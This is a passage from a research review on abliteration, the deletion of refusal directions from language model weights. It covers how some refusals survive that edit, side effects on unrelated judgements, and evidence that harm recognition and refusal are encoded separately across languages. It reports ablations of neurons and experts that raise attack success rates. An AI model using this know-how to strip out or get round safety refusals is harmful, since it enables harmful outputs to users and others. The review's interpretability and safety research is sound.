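The edit eliminated about 79% to 85% of the ordinary refusals but only 3% to 9% of the extended ones. However, the judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so a model that gave the neutral overview and then stopped could count as refusing. The results show that harmful answers remained rare, which is a weaker finding than the survival of explicit refusals.

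Damage from the edit may also explain part of the result. After the edit, about 11% of replies from the Llama with extended refusals were incoherent, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8. The ordinary Llama lost only 0.7 points and stayed fully coherent. Qwen2.5-3B is better evidence for the method because it kept a score of 90.9% with less damage. Its replies were 98.7% coherent, and its knowledge score fell by only half a point.

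Abu Shairah and colleagues think that the longer replies spread the refusal signal over more dimensions. Consistent with this, they measured that the edit reduced the distance between harmful and harmless requests by only 8 to 14 units in the models with extended refusals, compared with 29 to 34 in the others. Another possible explanation is that the decision to refuse depends partly on internal states that arise during the reply. These models had learned to refuse only after an overview, but the researchers computed the directions from the request, before the reply had begun.

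A later defence had more modest results. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) edited model weights to make the refusal direction harder to find. After abliteration, refusal was 2.16 points higher with the defence than without it in Llama-3-8B, and 14.70 points higher in Gemma-2-9B. But Gemma's rate of harmful outputs stayed about the same despite the extra refusals.

Extended refusals are delayed by design, but some models also refuse after they have started to help. In the *Autoresearch* tests, GLM-5.3-Flash answered fewer harmful requests when its replies could be longer, even with its refusal direction suppressed. One reason could be that a longer reply gives the model more chances to refuse. If it had an independent 2% chance of refusing at each sentence, it would refuse in about 18% of ten-sentence replies and 64% of fifty-sentence replies. In practice, the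 chances are not independent, and harmful text already written may make a refusal less likely.

Nobody has shown which internal signal causes these late refusals. They could depend on another direction, on incomplete suppression of the original one, or on the harmful text the model has already written. Comparing the model's internal states just before it starts to refuse with those at the same point in replies where it keeps complying would help identify the signal.

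### Changes in unrelated judgements

Deleting the refusal direction can change decisions that involve no refusal. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had models predict whether 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall the following week. The study compared the official versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model with abliterated copies from one publisher. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions from the same evidence, and none refused.

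The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Before collecting the data, Fafuła had registered the hypothesis that abliterated models would be more optimistic. They were no better at predicting the market.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited models' stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. Both models used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticize their own predictions, although Fafuła chose the list of words only after the experiment. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the shift, at least in Qwen, which followed the formatting and content instructions equally well before and after the edit.

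The simplest explanation is that the deleted direction carries information about caution or risk as well as refusal. But an equally large edit along an unrelated direction might also change a model's predictions, and the experiment had no control model to test this. Some overlap is plausible because, in earlier work, Arditi and colleagues' edit lowered scores on questions about popular falsehoods, and Yamaguchi and colleagues' ablation lowered scores on reasoning tests.

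## Is recognising harm stored separately from refusing?

Language models appear to recognise harm through one internal signal and refuse through another, and abliterated models keep most of the harm signal. The evidence for two signals comes mainly from steering experiments on intact models. The measurements in abliterated models cover only single English messages. They show that information about harm is still present, but not whether the model uses it.

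### Two signals at two positions

Chat software adds a few formatting tokens after a user's message to mark where it ends and the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of three chat models at the last token of the message and at the last formatting token.

When a model behaves as intended, it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a signal for harm looks the same as a signal for refusal. The researchers therefore examined the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. For each internal state h they computed

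s(h) = cos(h, average of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, average of answered harmless requests)

At the last token of the request, harmful requests that a model had answered mostly scored above zero, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly scored below zero, so the states were grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last formatting token, the signs reversed, and the states were grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

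Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Adding either one made Llama-3 8B refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. The harm direction had a much weaker effect in the other two models.

Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would produce different answers. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" for yes or "No" for no. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. If the two directions carried the same information, they should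 have changed the answers in the same way.

The result for the harm direction is more convincing because that direction pushed the models towards "Certainly", the opposite of a refusal. "No" is a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction may push a model towards it however the model judges the request, which could hide a change in judgement.

Harm directions also varied more with the subject than refusal directions did. In Qwen2 7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other kinds of harm, while the corresponding refusal directions averaged 0.89. A model seems to have several representations of harm that lead to much the same refusal.

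A detector built on the harm signal flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama-2 7B had answered, but only 59.3% in Llama-3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Those two models may not have recognised many of the requests they answered as harmful. Zhao and colleagues present their work as proof that the harm and refusal signals can be separated, and leave open how models with more than 8 billion parameters encode them.

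Later work supports the separation between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar structure in five model families, although the similarity between the two directions changes with depth. *SafeDepth* (2026) found that a classifier could detect harmful intent from a model's middle layers before later layers determined whether the model would refuse.

### From harm to refusal in Sarvam-30B

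If a model stores recognition of harm separately from refusal, one could be shared across languages while the other varies. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, an August 2026 study, tested this in Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. The researchers used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

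They first tested how well a classifier could identify the language of a request from the model's internal states. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Guessing would give 17%. The middle layers therefore carry much less information about language than the first and last ones.

The harm directions were nearly the same across languages in those middle layers. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was about 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and an Indian language. The English direction was longer, at 37.4 compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages, so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English. The model wrote almost entirely in Latin script while reasoning about requests in Indian languages, so the shared signal may be centred on English.

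The researchers compared replies that refused with replies that complied, at the point where the model output its verdict. The difference was almost perpendicular to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10 at any layer. It was concentrated late in the network, with its length growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

This late difference may describe refusals without causing them. When the researchers added it to the model's states, it produced at most one refusal in five attempts. The harm direction did cause refusals, but only if they kept adding it. Adding it once at layer 10 made a refusal about five times as probable in the prediction read off at that layer, but the effect had vanished by the output. Adding it at every generated token turned 65% of the harmful compliances into refusals (confidence interval 50% to 78%). The same treatment made the model refuse only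 4% of harmless requests, and a random direction of equal size turned about 13% of harmful compliances into refusals. Refusal in this model thus seems to build up while it writes, rather than being fixed by one reading of the request.

The last step concerns the parts that turn the signal into a refusal. In all but its first layer, Sarvam-30B sends each token through 6 of 128 small networks called experts. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts whose use was most closely related to whether a request was harmful, and measured the overlap between two lists as

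overlap = experts on both lists / experts on either list

The overlap between the lists of experts for English and the Indian languages averaged 0.43 at layer 11, which is the overlap when two lists share six experts (6 / 14). At layer 18 it was 0.03, about what chance would produce. The paper offers this as a possible explanation for why a model can recognise harm in two languages but refuse in only one. However, the experts were selected for their relation to harm, and nobody switched them off to see whether refusals in one language disappeared.

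The researchers repeated part of the work on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated model that also uses experts. It had a safety gap too, answering 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. The overlap between experts again peaked in the middle layers and fell to chance at the output. In both models, a late group of experts pushed towards refusal and an attention component pushed against it.

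Other results did not carry over to Qwen. Strengthening the experts that favour refusal raised Qwen's refusal rate by 24 points, to 59%, and stronger settings produced garbled text. The paper also treats the perpendicular geometry as specific to Sarvam-30B. The paper did not test whether Qwen's refusals build up as it writes, because the version used doesn't write out its reasoning.

Even ordinary chat models differ in which step fails, recognising harm or refusing. Aziz and colleagues used a classifier to decide which requests in low-resource languages were harmful, then added a direction that promotes refusal for those it flagged. The classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B still answered, so most of those failures came after detection. It had flagged only 6% of those that Gemma-2-9B still answered, so nearly all of that model's failures were in detection.

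### Neurons and pathways that languages share

Two studies looked for safety mechanisms shared across languages at the level of individual neurons, the small units inside each layer. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary replies, for English and each of six other languages. The neurons that another language shared with English made up less than 0.3% of the total. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for pathways, their term for connected neurons in successive layers, in English and nine other languages. They searched a different part of each layer than the first study did.

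Both studies disabled the shared parts and compared the result with that of disabling an equal number of random parts. The table shows average attack success rates (%) in the non-English languages, on translations of the same benchmark.

| Shared part and model | Before | Random parts disabled | Shared parts disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| Neurons, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3 | 34.4 | 40.7 |
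| Pathways, Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| Pathways, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |

The random controls barely changed anything, which is good evidence that the shared parts contribute to safety in several languages. Zhang and colleagues' figures don't support their stronger conclusion that other languages rely strictly on the neurons they share with English. Disabling the shared neurons raised Llama's rate by 6 points, whereas disabling each language's full set of safety neurons raised it by 37, in an average that includes English.

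The pathway results for Qwen have the opposite problem. Disabling the shared pathways raised the attack success rate to 91.7%, but disabling the full set, which contains them, raised it only to 82.7%, when it should have damaged safety at least as much. This may be because the larger intervention also made the model worse at writing harmful answers.

Neither study's method can distinguish neurons that recognise harm from neurons that help write a refusal. Both studies selected neurons by comparing harmful requests followed by refusals with harmless requests followed by ordinary answers, so either kind would be selected.

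### Safety features tied to a language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, examined how closely safety is linked to the language of a conversation. They used sparse autoencoders to find the five features that best predicted a harmful reply and the five that best identified the language, at every layer of three models and in eight languages. They then measured how similar the two sets' directions were.

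In the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the safety features were strongest, the average similarity between the two sets was 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In Gemma-2-9B, the two sets were largely separate at that depth. This difference affected what happened when the researchers suppressed the features linked to harmful replies in Hindi. All three models gave fewer harmful replies, but Llama and Qwen also wrote noticeably less of their text in Hindi, while Gemma's replies stayed in Hindi.

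Another test replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. The share of text in Vietnamese fell by 0.4 percentage points in Llama, 5 in Gemma and 61 in Qwen. The models rank in the same order by how similar their Vietnamese and Chinese features are. An edit aimed at safety can therefore change the language of the reply. This might contribute to the abliterated 8B Llama model's wrong-language replies in RefusEU, although nobody has tested that.

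Because every request in the study was potentially harmful, its "harm features" predict whether the reply will be harmful, not whether the model recognises the request as harmful. Language may therefore be entangled only with how the model responds, leaving its recognition of harm unaffected. The analysis also covers only five features of each kind, a small fraction of those the models use.

### Why cosines from different studies don't compare

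The studies report similarities from nearly 0 to 0.95, and it is tempting to line them up and conclude that harm is universal and refusal separate. The figures measure different things:

| Directions compared | Model | Where measured | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in English and in Indian languages | Sarvam-30B | In the request, layer 11 | 0.90 |
| Harm and the refusal difference | Sarvam-30B | In the request and at the verdict | At most 0.10 |
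| Harm and refusal | Llama-2 7B | Last request token and last formatting token | About 0.1 |
| English and Bashkir refusal | Qwen2.5-14B | Layer 30 | About −0.01 |
| Two readings of harmful minus harmless | Four small models | All tokens and last token | About 0.3 |

The last row shows how much the reading position matters. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed two directions at the same layer from the same kinds of harmful and harmless requests. One used the highest value of each activation entry across all tokens, and the other used only the last token. The directions were about 73° apart, yet each separated harmful from harmless requests well, even when applied to activations read the other way. Two directions can therefore have low cosine similarity without representing separate concepts. In both Sarvam-30B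 and Llama-2, the harm and refusal directions were computed from different token positions, so the steering experiments are better evidence of separation than the cosines.

Layer depth also matters. Wang and colleagues compared refusal directions across all layers, whereas Ivanova's Bashkir figure in the table is for a single layer before that signal's peak.

Chance similarity also depends on where researchers measure it. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine of about

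1 / √n

in size. With 4,000 dimensions this is 0.016, so a similarity of 0.10 would be well above chance. But if the states vary along only 15 dimensions, the typical value is 0.26, and 0.10 is below it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that this happens in real models. Just before the reply, the internal states of four models varied mainly along 8 to 15 dimensions. In OLMo-3 7B, a similarity had to exceed 0.41 at that point to stand out from chance.

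The direction also depends on which requests are compared. Subtracting activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones gives a different direction from subtracting activations for answered requests from those for refused ones, and it's not always clear from a direction's name which method a study used. Aziz and colleagues call their vector a harmfulness direction, but they compute it at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues locate refusal, and removing it stops refusals. Some of the harm signal that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages may therefore be a refusal signal too weak to cause a refusal.

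### Do abliterated models still recognise harm?

Because an intact model has separate signals for harm and refusal, recognition could plausibly survive the removal of refusal, but the edit could also damage both. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested whether recognition survives in two published abliterated Qwen models, each with fewer than a billion parameters. The test used harmless requests as a baseline and scored how far other requests departed from it. A random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one 95.2% and 93.7% of the time in the abliterated models, compared with 95.0% and 94.2% in the ordinary chat versions.

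Punctuation may explain much of this result. In the later study, Llorente-Saguer noticed that the harmful requests from the same collection all ended with a full stop, while the harmless ones almost never did. A classifier using only the final punctuation mark could tell them apart more than 99% of the time. The earlier test read the model's state at the last token, where such a difference would matter most.

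The later study removed the final punctuation and covered four model families, each with a version before chat training, an ordinary chat version and a published abliterated version. It also tested the signal on sets of requests not used to fit it. Across the 12 models, the signal had an average 98.2% chance of ranking a harmful request above a harmless one, and the abliterated versions were within 0.3 percentage points of their chat versions.

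That measure can hide losses at a stricter threshold. The study also reports how many harmful requests a simpler version of the test catches when it may wrongly flag only 1% of harmless ones. These percentages follow from its published figures:

| Family | Chat version | Abliterated version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 64.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 82.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.2 | 82.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 75.1 | 71.2 |

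The abliterated version caught fewer in every family. Some of the gap may come from choosing layers to suit the models without chat training, but the edit could also have weakened recognition somewhat.

Without the refusal direction, information about harm survives in the model's states across the request but is much harder to find at the last token, where the reply begins. Llorente-Saguer deleted the direction from the recorded states of intact chat models and trained a new classifier to detect harm. When the classifier read all the tokens, it did about as well as before. At the last token, its ranking accuracy fell by 19 to 40 points, and in Llama-3.2 1B it fell from 99.9% to 60.1%.

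The harm signal was almost as readable in the models without chat training, so it probably comes from general text rather than safety training. A model may represent a request for help with poisoning someone as harmful for the same reason that it represents the request as being about poison. Finding the signal after safety removal therefore doesn't prove that a safety disposition survived.

Reblitz-Richardson comes closer to testing whether an ablated model still uses what it knows. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3 7B reduced refusals from 25% of the test requests to none, while its score on moral judgements hardly changed (0.73 and 0.75). But intact moral judgement is weak evidence that the signal behind refusal is intact, because judging whether a described action is wrong is different from recognising a harmful request, and because Reblitz-Richardson also found that about three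 quarters of what drives refusal in this model lies outside the representation of moral content.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on between 50 and 400 harmful requests with compliant answers, then measured the harm signal. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm signal on those requests was almost unchanged. The refusal signal also changed little, so the test doesn't show that this training preserves recognition in particular. The training may change how the models respond to both signals.

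None of these tests used other languages or long conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied intact models under attack over several turns and found that harm directions separated requests more reliably than refusal-related directions did. Researchers could ask an abliterated model Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm, either in Korean or at turn 20, and compare its answers with the original model's.
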